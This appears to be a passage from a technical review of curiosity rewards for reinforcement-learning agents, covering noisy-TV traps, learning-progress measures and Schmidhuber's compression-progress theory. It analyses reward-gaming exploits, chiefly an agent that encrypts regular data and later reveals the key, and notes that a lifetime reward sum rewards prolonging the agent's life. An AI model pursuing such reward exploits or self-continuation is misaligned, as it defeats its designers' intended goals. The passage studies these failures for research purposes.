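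In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent rewarded with both this bonus and the game score averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for the average human and 400 for an agent with a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen. Once the agent had collected the points it knew how to get, it often stayed near danger, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments remain rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach.

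The method makes the prediction target a deterministic function of the input, but the agent can still get a new input each time it looks. A coin toss gives only two images, and f̂ soon learns both. A television with thousands of photographs keeps showing images that f̂ has not seen, and one with random pixels almost never repeats an image.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested this in Minigrid, a simple world of rooms on a grid. They made an otherwise useless action fill about half of the next observation with random values. Random network distillation explored well without the noise but badly with it. It also failed in *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders* when an extra action replaced the screen with random photographs.

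The opposite failure is a predictor that learns too easily. *How to Break Your Random Network Distillation* reports an experiment with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow simple local rules. When the target network f and the predictor f̂ both looked only at small neighbourhoods of cells, f̂ learned the transformation in general, and new scenes no longer produced extra reward. In another version, a bug gave f new random weights in every episode, and the reward went up because f̂ had to learn everything again.

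### Asking several predictors

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta proposed another substitute in 2019. The agent trains several predictors, and its reward is the variance of their forecasts. The forecasts differ where data are scarce. With enough data, they should converge even for noise, since each predictor learns to forecast the average.

In an idealised case, each predictor estimates the mean of a noisy quantity with variance σ² from its own n samples. The variance across their estimates is then σ²/n, which goes to zero as n grows, but noise with a hundred times the variance takes a hundred times as many samples to reach the same level. For whole images, the network also has to learn that nothing in the current screen helps predict the next one.

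The results of Mavor-Parker and colleagues are consistent with this. Ensembles handled the noisy action in Minigrid but not the random photographs in the two video games, and in *Super Mario Bros.* they did considerably worse with random pixels than with photographs. The researchers think these estimates fail when the trap contains many new states.

### Subtracting the noise

Their own method estimates the noise and removes it from the reward. The network predicts the next observation s and also the variance v it expects around that prediction μ. For a single number, the training loss is

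(s − μ)²/v + λ·log v,

and the reward is

r = (s − μ)² − η·v.

A larger v reduces the effect of errors on the first term of the loss but increases the second term. For a given set of errors, the loss is lowest when v is the mean squared error divided by λ. With λ and η both equal to 1, a noise source therefore gives no reward on average once the network has learned its variance. For the two video games, the researchers set η to 2, which makes the average reward for noise negative. The agent then has a reason to avoid unpredictable places, including any it would have to pass through to reach something worth learning.

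In Minigrid, with λ = 0.1, the agent explored almost as well with the noisy action as without it, finding 92 new states instead of 100. With λ = 1, it found only 5 instead of 85. An agent in an unfamiliar world has no such comparison to use for tuning λ.

The formula also can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty by itself. The variance v that minimises the loss includes all the network's current errors, even those it could still learn to avoid. If the network learns v faster than μ, the reward for a learnable place disappears too early. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee a clean separation, and that variance estimates may be unreliable in states unlike the training data. A curious agent is meant to seek out such states.

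They also found an unintended trap in the Atari game *Bank Heist*, where the player drives through mazes and robs banks. The banks move to random places whenever the car leaves a maze and comes back. An agent with the intrinsic curiosity module explored at first, then kept driving in and out while dropping dynamite. Subtracting the estimated noise from its reward stopped this behavior.

Bhaskara and Wang instead set the reward to the predictor's current error minus an estimate of the error that will remain when the predictor has finished learning. A small network, the critic, learns to make this estimate. They expect it to learn quickly because it only has to estimate how hard a transition is to predict. In a small grid world with both learnable and random transitions, the predictor became more accurate with this reward than with rewards for prediction error, for reaching rarely visited states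 or from random network distillation. But the critic trains on the errors the predictor makes just after each update, so early in training its estimate can count error that further learning would remove as noise.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, go back to measuring improvement. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), uses two networks. The first is a dynamics model, which predicts the next observation from the current observation o_t and the action a_t. Its error is

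ε_t = log(mean squared error of the prediction).

The dynamics model trains at regular intervals, and the agent keeps a queue of its recent errors. The second network, the error model g, learns from this queue to predict the error that the previous version of the dynamics model would have made. The reward is the difference,

r_t = g(o_t, a_t) − ε_t.

Suppose the previous version had a mean squared error of 8 in a corridor and the current version has 4. With natural logarithms, the reward is ln 8 − ln 4, or about 0.69. In front of a screen of static, the error stays around 8 and the reward averages about zero. The agent computes ε_t on a new observation before the dynamics model has trained on it, so it isn't rewarded for the false progress described in the die example.

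The logarithm makes the reward depend on proportional improvement. Reducing the error from 0.002 to 0.001 also earns 0.69, although the agent could hardly detect the difference. In a fully predictable place, the error might keep halving for a long time, earning the same reward each time.

Hou and colleagues support the method with a theorem about information gain. Let θ stand for the settings of the dynamics model, with a prior probability distribution before some data D and a posterior distribution after. They assume that the log-probability of the data under θ is −c·log MSE(θ) plus a constant, where MSE is the mean squared error and c is positive. The theorem's version of the reward is

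r = E_prior[log MSE(θ)] − log MSE(θ_D),

where θ_D fits the data at least as well as the posterior does on average. The theorem has two parts: r ≥ IG/c, where IG is the information gain, and, under a further condition, r is zero exactly when IG is zero.

The first part follows from two bounds. By the assumption, c·r is the log-probability of the data under θ_D minus the average log-probability under the prior. The choice of θ_D makes the log-probability under θ_D at least the posterior average. By Jensen's inequality, the prior average is at most log p(D), the log-probability of the data overall. So c·r is at least the posterior average minus log p(D), and this difference is the information gain.

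Hou and colleagues conclude that the reward is a "monotone indicator" of information gain, meaning that the two rise together. A lower bound doesn't establish this. If one observation has IG = 1 and r = 5, and another has IG = 2 and r = 2, both satisfy the bound with c = 1, but the observation with less information gain gets the higher reward.

The theorem's assumptions do not rule out such cases either. The following example, which is not in the paper, uses c = 1 and measures everything in bits. In the first case, two explanations are equally probable beforehand, and the data favour one by a factor of a million. The information gain is about 1 bit and the reward is about 10. In the second case, four explanations are equally probable beforehand, and the data favour one over each of the others by a factor of a thousand. The information gain is nearly 2 bits, but the reward is only about 7.5.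 The reward also depends on how badly the rejected explanations fit the data, which has little to do with how much the agent learned.

A second theorem is meant to show why the agent needs the error model. According to the theorem, comparing with a single earlier setting θ, without averaging, can give a negative reward even though the agent has gained information. The proof needs a θ that fits the data better than θ_D, but none exists if θ_D is the best possible fit, as Hou and colleagues recommend. Averaging is still sensible in practice because single errors fluctuate, but the theorem doesn't prove that it is necessary.

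The assumption about the likelihood comes from a model in which every observation carries independent Gaussian noise with the same variance. A noisy TV is much noisier than its surroundings, so the model excludes the situation that LPM is meant to handle. Hou and colleagues say that the theorems are hard to analyse without the Gaussian assumption and refer to their experiments, in which the noise consisted of random photographs, pixels and numbers.

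### How well it explores

The first exploration test was a three-dimensional maze with three rooms and 2,176 reachable states. One version had no noise, one had a wall of random pixels in the middle room, and one replaced the view with a random photograph when the agent stood idle. Hou and colleagues write that LPM covered the most states in all three versions, but according to their figure caption, a rival method called EDT covered the most in the noise-free maze, with 1,276.1 states. EDT rewards observations that are many steps away from anything earlier in the episode.

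The other figures support the caption. LPM visited 1,434.0 states with the noisy wall, 1,340.0 with the noisy action, and 1,347.6 on average across the three mazes, so it visited about 1,269 in the noise-free maze, slightly fewer than EDT. LPM's lead in the two noisy mazes is undisputed.

The second test used MountainCar, in which a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill. The researchers divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many each agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and returned random numbers in place of its position and speed.

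| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Inverse-dynamics curiosity | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| EME, another novelty bonus | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Subtracting estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |

Inverse-dynamics curiosity, the method used by the intrinsic curiosity module, nearly stopped exploring when the agent could make its own noise. LPM's exploration fell the least, but it ranked only fifth of seven methods without noise. Its lead over ensembles in the noisy version is uncertain because each method had only five runs and LPM's result had a spread of ±14.6 percentage points. Noise subtraction did poorly even without noise, which may be partly because it is sensitive to settings.

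In Atari games with a similar noisy action, LPM scored highest in four of six comparisons, and the noise lowered its score by less than 5% in every game. In a grid world where the agent had to get past deadly lava, LPM did about as well as the intrinsic curiosity module.

### What still earns a reward

Even a perfect measure of learning would attract an agent to noise for a while, because noise has statistics to learn. Hou and colleagues showed their networks pairs of handwritten digits in which a zero was always followed by the same zero, and a one by a random digit from 2 to 9. A network can still learn from the random pairs what the average of the digits looks like. LPM's reward was about the same for both kinds of pair at first and reached zero after roughly 150 steps. With noise subtraction, the reward took about 400 steps to reach zero and differed between the two kinds of pair in the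 meantime. An agent that met a new source of noise every 150 steps could keep collecting LPM's reward.

Small differences are also hard to measure. If an agent's errors in some place have a standard deviation of 1 and their true average has fallen by 0.01, the agent needs about 20,000 errors from before the change and 20,000 from after it to reduce the standard error of the comparison to 0.01. With fewer, most of the progress it measures is chance, and comparing errors on different data can also create false progress. Random changes cancel out over time if losses count against gains. But *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) describes a common way of choosing practice tasks that gives priority to any large change in performance, including a decline. This lets an agent relearn what it may have forgotten, but it also means random changes in either direction raise a task's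 priority. For example, if an agent has a 50% chance of success at a task and compares its success rates over successive batches of 100 attempts, the average size of the apparent change is about 5.6 percentage points, however many batches it compares.

Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, object to any measure of progress based on changes in error. A network's error can stay flat for a long time before suddenly improving, or rise for a while before it falls. A reward based on the change would be zero while the error was flat and negative while it rose, even though the network was learning. They apply the same criticism to LPM, which in their view improves the estimate of the wrong quantity.

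The alternative reward is based on the network's parameters. Each observation pushes every parameter in some direction (the gradient), and a running average of recent pushes (the momentum) tracks their overall direction. The reward is high when an observation pushes strongly on parameters that are already moving steadily. Noise pushes parameters in inconsistent directions, so its effects mostly cancel in the average. Schmidhuber mentioned a reward for predicted changes in the weights in 1991, but without this filter.

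Blad and colleagues tested the reward on an image classifier that chose among four groups of images, whose labels had 0%, 50%, 67% and 75% irreducible noise. When rewarded for error, the classifier favoured the noisiest group. With the new reward, it chose the four groups nearly equally, so it no longer preferred noise but still spent about a quarter of its time on the noisiest group. In four maze tasks, using the new reward in the intrinsic curiosity module restored exploration that the module had lost because of noise.

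In another experiment, Blad and colleagues gave each image a permanent but arbitrary label, so a picture of a cat might be labelled a dog. The classifier could learn these labels only by memorising them, but doing so still produced a reward for learning. The researchers accept that a network may learn things that never prove useful for its task.

This remains a problem even if the agent measures its learning perfectly. An agent might watch two screens, one showing live static and the other a looped recording of static. The live static soon stops giving any reward for progress. If the recording has 1,000 frames of 1,000 black or white pixels, it contains a million random bits, and an agent with enough memory can learn them all without learning anything else. Its error over one pass through the loop would fall from a million bits to zero, compared with a fall of 3 bits for the corridor.

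## Compression progress: the reward defined and added up over a lifetime

Schmidhuber's 2008 framework rewards an agent for shortening the whole description of its past. An agent that memorises a looped recording of static can cut its prediction error by a million bits, but it needs about a million bits of memory to do so. If the description length includes the compressor, memorising one pass of the recording saves nothing, because this only moves the bits from the stored data into the compressor.

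### Paying for saved bits

The agent first stores all its observations, actions and rewards in raw form. Schmidhuber calls these data "holy" because they are the only basis for whatever the agent can know about the world. He estimates that a human brain could store a lifetime of such data. If each of its 10¹⁴ synapses holds 6 bits, half the total capacity, spread over a lifetime of 3 × 10⁹ seconds, allows about 100,000 bits per second, roughly what a film of reasonable resolution needs.

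A compressor p works on the stored history and learns to encode it in fewer bits. When it succeeds, the agent receives an intrinsic reward for the bits saved. A controller, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses actions to maximise the expected sum of these rewards over the rest of the agent's life,

u(t) = E[ r_int(t+1) + r_int(t+2) + … + r_int(T) ],

where T is the last time step. There is no discount factor. Schmidhuber notes that a sum of this kind takes the agent's remaining lifespan into account, so actions that prolong its life can raise the total.

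The reward depends on how the agent measures the cost C of a compressed history. Let h(≤t) be the history up to time t, and p a program that reproduces it. The simplest measure is the length of the program in bits,

C(p, h(≤t)) = l(p).

The lowest possible value is (roughly) the Kolmogorov complexity of the history, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. No general method can find that program. Schmidhuber's alternative measure adds the program's runtime τ,

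C(p, h(≤t)) = l(p) + log₂ τ(p, h(≤t)),

so that halving the runtime is worth one bit. Suppose one program has 100 bits and takes 2²⁰ steps (about a million), while another has 110 bits and takes 2⁸ steps (256). The 100-bit program costs less if only length counts, but if time counts too, it costs 120 and the other costs 118. With this measure, an agent can also earn reward by speeding up a program without discovering anything new in its data. A thousandfold speed-up is worth about 10 bits.

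In its simplest form, the reward is

r_int(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1)),

where p(t) is the compressor before it learns from the latest observation and p(t+1) is the compressor afterwards. Program length doesn't quite fit this formula if we take it literally, because the agent had p(t) before the latest observation arrived, so p(t) can't reproduce it. The formula makes sense if C(p, h) is the cost of encoding h with the help of p, meaning the length of the compressor plus the bits it needs for the data. Herrmann and Schmidhuber count the cost in this way.

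Schmidhuber insists on testing the old and new compressors on the same data. Suppose the history so far takes 1,000 bits to describe, a new observation adds 50, and learning then shortens the description by 30. Comparing both compressors on the longer history gives a reward of 1,050 − 1,020 = 30 bits. If the agent instead compared its old description of the old history with its new description of the longer one, the reward would be 1,000 − 1,020 = −20 bits, and the agent would be penalized for an observation it learned from. Over a lifetime, that faulty reward would add up to the first description length minus the last. The agent would therefore do best to keep its history as easy to describe as possible, which makes a dark room ideal.

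Re-encoding a long history takes time, so Schmidhuber lets the compressor run in parallel with the controller. The parallel process takes a snapshot of the history, measures the old compressor on it, trains the compressor, and measures the new version on the same snapshot. The reward may therefore arrive long after the actions that led to it, and it shrinks as the agent learns. Schmidhuber says traditional reinforcement learning algorithms are not guaranteed to behave optimally in such conditions. His reference point for the best possible behaviour is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which needs unlimited computing time.

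### What the rewards add up to

It is possible to work out what the sum of these rewards comes to, although the following derivation is not in Schmidhuber's paper. Let the arrival cost of an observation be the number of extra bits that the current compressor needs for it,

a(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t), h(≤t)).

Substituting this into the reward gives

r_int(t+1) = a(t+1) + C(p(t), h(≤t)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1)).

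In the sum over a lifetime, each description length appears once with a minus sign and once, a step later, with a plus sign. Everything cancels except the first and the last:

Σ r_int = Σ a + C(p(1), h(≤1)) − C(p(T), h(≤T)).

The total reward is the number of bits needed to encode the observations as they arrive, plus a starting constant, minus the final description length. The agent therefore gains most from data that take many bits to encode when they arrive but few in the end.

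The table applies this to 1,000 bits of data, leaving out the starting constant and the length of the initial compressor.

| Data | Cost on arrival | Final description | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses of a fair coin | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Zeros, which the compressor already expects | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Output of a 100-bit rule that the agent finds after all the data | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
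| Output of the same rule, found after 200 bits | 200 | 100 | 100 |

The agent that finds the rule sooner receives less reward, because it can predict the remaining 800 bits and needs no extra storage to encode them when they arrive. An agent that knew the rule from the start would receive no reward.

The same thing happens with the earlier coin that lands heads 90% of the time. An agent that treats the coin as fair for 1,000 tosses, and only then learns the bias, uses 1,000 bits to encode the tosses as they arrive. It can then re-encode them in about 469 bits, plus about 5 bits to state the bias with reasonable precision, so its lifetime reward is about 526 bits. An agent that updates its estimate by counting after every toss uses only about 474 bits as the tosses arrive, and its final description is about the same length. Its lifetime reward is about zero, although it has learned the same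 bias and made better predictions along the way.

There is a general reason for this. The bits needed to encode each observation when it arrives add up to the length of a valid code, since a receiver running the same learning algorithm could decode the observations one by one. Herrmann and Schmidhuber mention this method, called prequential coding, as a way to approximate the total description length from the area under a training loss curve. When the approximation is good, the lifetime compression progress is close to zero. The total is large only if the compressor misses a regularity while the data arrive and finds it later. An agent therefore has a reason to postpone learning and look for or build sources whose pattern is hidden at first, such as a device that encrypts simple data and later reveals the key.

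The looped recording of static also fits the formula. The agent earns nothing on the first pass. If it watches a full second pass before noticing the repetition, that pass takes another million bits to encode at first and almost none afterwards, so the agent earns about a million bits. If it recognises the loop after one repeated frame of 1,000 bits, it earns only about 1,000.

Testing on the whole history also increases the reward for a discovery that applies to more of the stored data. In the earlier example of a corridor with an unchanging view, the agent's error on a single visit could fall by at most 3 bits. But a hundred visits took about 35 bits to encode as they arrived, and the final predictor can re-encode all of them in about 10. The compression progress is about 25 bits, not counting the length of the predictor.

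### Science, art, music and jokes

In Schmidhuber's theory, data are beautiful to an observer who can describe them briefly, and interesting while that description is getting shorter. He argues that the desire for compression progress explains much of what scientists, artists, musicians and comedians do.

Scientists choose experiments in search of simple laws that shorten the record of their observations, and Schmidhuber reserves the word "discovery" for an unusually large saving. General relativity, for example, shortened the record further by explaining deviations from Newton's predictions. Artists combine familiar things so that the whole takes fewer bits to describe than its parts do separately. A listener choosing a song should avoid one they have just heard ten times in a row, or one whose rhythm and tonality are completely unfamiliar. Schmidhuber suggests that Schönberg's twelve-tone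 music is less popular than pop because most listeners can't find its structure, and that those who have studied the technique tend to like it more.

Schmidhuber, in *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation*, also analyses a joke about the "Four Big F's" that drive living things: feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. A reader who expects another word beginning with F needs extra bits to encode "mating", then sees the connection and saves some of them. The joke depends on the reader seeing the connection late, and the 900-bit reward in the table depends on a similar delay.

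The evidence for these claims is mostly anecdotal. Schmidhuber recalls noticing his own idiotic grin in the mirror whenever he got better at juggling. He also cites a 2005 study by Baldi and Itti, in which a measure of information gain explained some patterns of human visual attention better than earlier approaches. For a more direct test, he proposes asking people to predict unfamiliar sequences and rate their enjoyment, to see whether enjoyment peaks when their predictions are improving fastest. He leaves aside pleasures that come from other rewards, such as a hot bath on a cold day or a song that someone associates with their first kiss. Even if every good joke and every good theory produces compression progress, an agent that maximises it might produce neither, since other data could yield more.

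Schmidhuber sets aside cases where curiosity is harmful. He writes that a universal learning algorithm could in principle discover whether curiosity is useful in its environment, but he wants to build the drive in anyway to save the computing time this would take. The designer then supplies the assumption that compression is worthwhile, and the agent has no reason to test it.

He presented the theory on 3 October 2009 at the Singularity Summit in New York, a conference on the future of AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, has an audio recording in the archive on its *Singularity Summit* page. According to The New Atlantis's live blog of the event (2009), he told the audience that the number of bits matters less than how that number changes as learning improves. He contrasted a robot sitting in a dark room with one listening to music, and claimed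 that one caricaturist could draw Barack Obama's face in five lines.

The blogger objected that compression might be a useful metaphor for some of what minds do, but that this doesn't show it is how minds work. The blogger also argued that people admire a Jackson Pollock painting, not the simple equations that may lie behind it. The point about Pollock is weaker than it looks, because in Schmidhuber's theory the reward comes from finding the regularity, and a viewer needs the whole painting to do that. The objection about metaphor is harder to answer without experiments like the ones Schmidhuber proposed.

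### Coherence progress

Some compressors, such as the file-compression program gzip, don't learn. Gzip always encodes the same file in the same way, so it would never earn a reward under Schmidhuber's formula. Yet it can detect that a new observation has something in common with old ones. In *Coherence Progress* (2011), Schaul, Pape and colleagues proposed measuring this overlap separately from learning. They also pointed out that the ideal compressor, which always finds the shortest program, is fixed and so can't make learning progress either.

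Let l(x) be the compressed length of x. The similarity of two sets of observations is the number of bits saved by compressing them together,

s(a, b) = l(a) + l(b) − l(a ∪ b).

The coherence of a history is the average similarity between its two parts over many ways of splitting it. Coherence progress is the increase in coherence when a new observation arrives. A blank observation adds nothing because it takes almost no bits to describe, and a random one adds nothing because it has nothing in common with the rest of the history.

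In *Artificial Curiosity for Autonomous Space Exploration*, Graziano, Glasmachers and colleagues suggest using this measure to guide planetary rovers. They compare two kinds of observation. When each observation shares 80% of its information with every other, as individual stones might, progress is high at first and fades after about 15 observations. When the overlap is about 10%, as it might be between planets, progress only begins after about 20 observations but lasts much longer. A rover that always chose the most immediate progress would therefore study the stones rather than the planets.

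Schaul and colleagues work through the case of identical random strings of n bits. When the history already contains t copies, one more adds n/2^t bits of reward. If n is 1,000, the second copy adds 500 bits, the third 250 and the fourth 125, so the reward for repetition soon fades. However, each new random string starts the series again, which allows an exploit they do not discuss. An agent that can record 1,000 bits of static and play them back once earns 500 bits, and it can repeat this with new static indefinitely without learning anything or changing its compressor.

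In their main test, Schaul and colleagues gave a program 50 long Wikipedia articles about animals and let it repeatedly add whichever article increased coherence most. Starting from "Human", it chose "Chimpanzee", "Hippopotamus", "Jaguar" and "Leopard". It never picked a blank article or a randomly scrambled one, and it always preferred a new animal to a repeated one.

The preference for new animals is surprising. No article has more in common with "Human" than a second copy of "Human", so by the formula the copy should have added at least as much as any other article. Perhaps the compressor missed repetitions that were far apart in the text, or the program counted a repeated article only once. The result for the scrambled article is easier to explain, because the program looked only one step ahead and a random text brings no reward until its second copy.

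### Predicting where progress will come from

An agent can measure compression progress only after it has spent effort on the data. Herrmann and Schmidhuber want a way to choose what to study before spending that effort. In *Position*, a set of conference slides on this work, they define interestingness as "expected future compression progress under further engagement".

They join the agent's compressed past and a new object into a single string, then track the length of its shortest description as the permitted runtime grows. The length stays level for a while, then drops when a longer computation makes a shorter description possible. They ask how likely another drop is, given the curve so far.

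The answer depends mainly on what they call the stagnation length, t − m. Here m is the complexity in bits of the model behind the last drop, and t is the complexity up to which the agent has seen the curve. If short strings are more probable than long ones, then

P(another drop) = 2^(−(t − m) + O(log n)),

where n is the length of the string. Each extra bit of stagnation halves the probability, so ten extra bits reduce it about a thousandfold. The term O(log n) allows for an error that can be large for long strings, which means that the formula says little about short periods of stagnation.

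Herrmann and Schmidhuber convert stagnation length into runtime using the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time that a halting program of a given length can run. This function grows faster than any computable function, so one more bit of stagnation can correspond to an enormously long computation. The probability of another breakthrough therefore falls extremely slowly in elapsed time, and a real agent can't use the theorem to decide when to give up.

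The result also depends on how the world produces strings. If they come from random programs, the probability of another drop still halves with each bit of stagnation, but when the current description is 100 bits longer than t, another drop is about 99 times as likely as in the previous case, and the expected progress is about 2,475 times as large. If faster programs are also more likely, the probability of another drop is close to zero. In the first two cases, the number and size of earlier drops hardly matter compared with how recent the last one was. Herrmann and Schmidhuber contrast this with practical methods that rely on the size of recent progress.

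They tested the idea at realistic runtimes by running every program up to a certain length in three simple systems. The runs included about 2.3 billion programs in Brainfuck, a programming language with eight instructions, and about 34 million starting states of a cellular automaton. Each run could last up to 100,000 steps. In all three systems, the longer a run had gone without progress, counted here in ordinary steps, the less progress remained on average. But the programs were very short, and no agent was choosing what to study.

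The theorems and experiments both describe strings drawn at random. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that for every valid pattern of drops, including a large discovery after a long stagnation, there are strings that closely follow it, but that such strings are rare under these assumptions. An agent that makes its own data can construct one of these rare strings.

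## Machines that encrypt data and then reveal the key

An agent rewarded for compression progress gains most from data that take many bits to store on arrival and few bits later. Encrypted data behave like this if the key arrives later. Encryption makes even a long row of zeros look random, and the key turns it back into zeros. In 2009, two people argued from this that an agent could earn enormous compression progress without learning anything worthwhile.

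### The device and the seed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recalls in *Unforeseen maximum* that Schmidhuber gave a talk at the Singularity Summit proposing the gain in compression of sensory data as the best and most moral goal for an AI, since it would lead the AI to do science and make art. In the question period, Yudkowsky replied that the AI would instead build devices that generate random secret keys, use them to encrypt very regular streams of ones and zeros, and then show the AI the keys.

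The only detailed account of this exchange comes from one of the two people in it. The New Atlantis's live blog of the talk doesn't cover the questions or mention a moral goal for AI. Yudkowsky's objection applies to any agent with this reward, regardless of what Schmidhuber claimed that day.

Steve Rayhawk described the other version privately to Moshe Looks, who published it in a two-page conference paper, *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (2010). A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a random seed into a long sequence that looks random to any observer with limited computing power. Rayhawk's agent watches a generator turn a seed of n bits into 2ⁿ bits of output. A 30-bit seed produces about a billion bits. The agent has to store them all because it can't find a pattern. Then it looks up the seed, which was accessible all along, and replaces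 the record with the seed and the generator's code. The saving can be made arbitrarily large. Looks remarks that most people would find this very uninteresting.

The two versions are similar. One common way to encrypt a message is to expand the key into a long keystream and flip the message's bits wherever the keystream has a 1. If the message is 00000000 and the keystream is 10110100, the encrypted message is also 10110100. A device that encrypts zeros this way therefore outputs the same bits as a pseudorandom generator with the key as its seed. The main difference is that Yudkowsky's agent builds the device, while Rayhawk's only needs to find one.

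Such generators are common in machine learning. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the one in Jax, a widely used programming library, which produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key. The static on a simulated noisy television usually also comes from a pseudorandom generator, so an agent that learned the seed could in principle compress it.

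### Why the data look random before the key arrives

Cryptographers define a pseudorandom generator by the tests that its output passes. Let G be a program that stretches a seed s of k bits into L bits, and let u be a string of L truly random bits. A test D reads a string and answers 0 or 1. G is a pseudorandom generator if, for every test D that runs in polynomial time,

| Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1] | ≤ ε(k),

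where ε(k) shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in k as the seed gets longer. In other words, no reasonably fast test can tell the generator's output from real randomness noticeably more often than by luck. An equivalent condition is that no fast predictor can guess the next bit from the earlier ones noticeably better than by tossing a coin.

A fast compressor therefore can't shorten the output either. Fewer than one truly random string in a million can be shortened by 20 bits, because there are too few short descriptions for the rest. If a fast compressor could regularly save 20 bits on the generator's output, checking for that saving would be a fast test to distinguish the output from random strings, and by definition no such test exists.

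Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. They exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and modern cryptography relies on that assumption. The definition also concerns what happens as seeds get longer, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular cipher with a 256-bit key is safe. In practice, though, an agent has little chance of guessing such a key. There are about 10⁷⁷ possibilities, and a computer that tested a billion billion of them per second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all. In *The Doghouse*, a post on Schneier on Security, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier rules out a search of this size even for a quantum computer, but adds that real code-breakers look for shortcuts. If the agent found one, the cipher would stop producing reward, and the agent would have a reason to switch to a better cipher.

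The number of bits the agent needs therefore depends on whether it sees the key or the data first. If it sees the key first, it can compute the data and needs no further bits to store it. If it sees the data first, it must store every bit. In classical information theory, the total is the same in either order. Finzi and colleagues prove that for observers limited to polynomial time, the total depends on the order, assuming suitable one-way functions exist. They give the example of two large primes and their product. An observer who has seen the primes can compute the product, but one who has seen only the product can't feasibly recover the primes.

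### A day's data under one key

At Schmidhuber's estimate of 100,000 bits of sensory data per second, an agent receives 8.64 billion bits a day. Suppose they all come from a device that encrypts zeros with one 256-bit key and shows the key at midnight, which takes less than three thousandths of a second. If the cipher's code takes 10,000 bits, the agent can then compress the day's record to about 10,256 bits. It receives the reduction as reward, which is more than 99.999% of the day's data. On later days it already has the code, so each day adds only a new key to the description.

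Hardly anything else could earn the agent more reward than this device. By the formula for the lifetime total, leaving out the starting constant, the reward can't exceed the number of bits used to encode the observations as they arrive, because the final description can't be shorter than zero bits. A sensible compressor never uses much more than one bit for each bit of raw data, since it can always store the data unchanged. The agent therefore can't earn much more than the number of bits its sensors deliver, and with the device it earns nearly that much. Over the lifetime of 3 × 10⁹ seconds that Schmidhuber assumes, the sensors deliver 300 trillion bits, while the daily keys add up to about 9 million.

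The bound fails if the compressor assigns high probability to the wrong values. Suppose it gives each bit a 90% chance of being a 1, and a device then outputs only zeros. Each zero takes 3.32 bits to encode, so the day's data take about 28.7 billion bits. If the compressor then learns to predict the zeros, its reward is more than three times the supposed maximum. A designer can prevent this by letting the compressor store any frame uncompressed and mark it as raw. With frames of 10,000 bits, the mark adds one bit per frame and raises the maximum by only 0.01%.

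Ordinary learning helps too. After a thousand ones, the counting rule from the earlier examples gives a zero such a low probability that encoding one takes about 10 bits. But the rule adjusts quickly, and it encodes a thousand ones followed by a thousand zeros in only about 2,005 bits.

Natural science could match the device only if everything the agent observed looked random at first and turned out to follow a rule. Suppose instead that the agent points a camera at the world and can already predict half of the data, and that another quarter is camera noise. Even a perfect theory of the remaining quarter would save only 2.16 billion bits that day. Once the agent knows a law of nature, it can predict later observations of the same kind, so they bring no further reward, whereas the device can use a new key every day.

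The agent might still do some science while the device runs. It may have years of old observations that it hasn't fully explained, and working on them takes computing time but no new sensor data. However, compressing these observations further can save only a limited number of bits. After that, the main ways to increase the reward are to live longer and to add more sensors to observe encrypted zeros.

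### How much the reward depends on runtime

Looks points out that the exploit depends on how the agent penalizes computing time and on which programs its compressor can find. The paper covers three cases.

In the first case, runtime is not penalized, so the agent can write a program that stores roughly the first n bits of the output, tries every seed until one reproduces them, and prints the rest. This program is about as short as one that contains the seed. Learning the seed therefore yields no compression progress, and the agent has no incentive to encrypt data and then reveal the key.

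In the second case, the cost of a program is its length plus the logarithm of its runtime, as in the second of Schmidhuber's two measures. Looks concludes that learning the seed then saves only about log n bits. The conclusion is right, but the costs that lead to it need correcting. Without the seed, the program stores n bits and tries up to 2ⁿ seeds, each of which takes about n steps to check, so it costs

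n + log₂(n·2ⁿ) = 2n + log₂ n.

With the seed, the program still stores n bits, and printing 2ⁿ bits of output takes at least 2ⁿ steps, so it costs

n + log₂(2ⁿ) = 2n.

The difference is log₂ n. Looks gives the two costs as about n + log n and n. Both figures leave out n bits, so the difference is the same.

It does matter that the output is 2ⁿ bits long. No agent will ever see 2²⁵⁶ bits. If the output has L bits, and L is much smaller than 2ⁿ, printing it adds only log₂ L to the second cost, and the saving becomes

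n + log₂ n − log₂ L.

For a 256-bit key and a day's data, this is 256 + 8 − 33, or about 231 bits. The table compares the three cases, leaving out the code for the generator.

| How the agent treats runtime | Cost before it learns the key (bits) | Cost afterwards (bits) | Reward (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime is free | about 256 | 256 | about 0 |
| Cost includes log₂ of the runtime | about 520 | about 289 | about 231 |
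| The agent can't search the keys | 8.64 billion | 256 | 8.64 billion |

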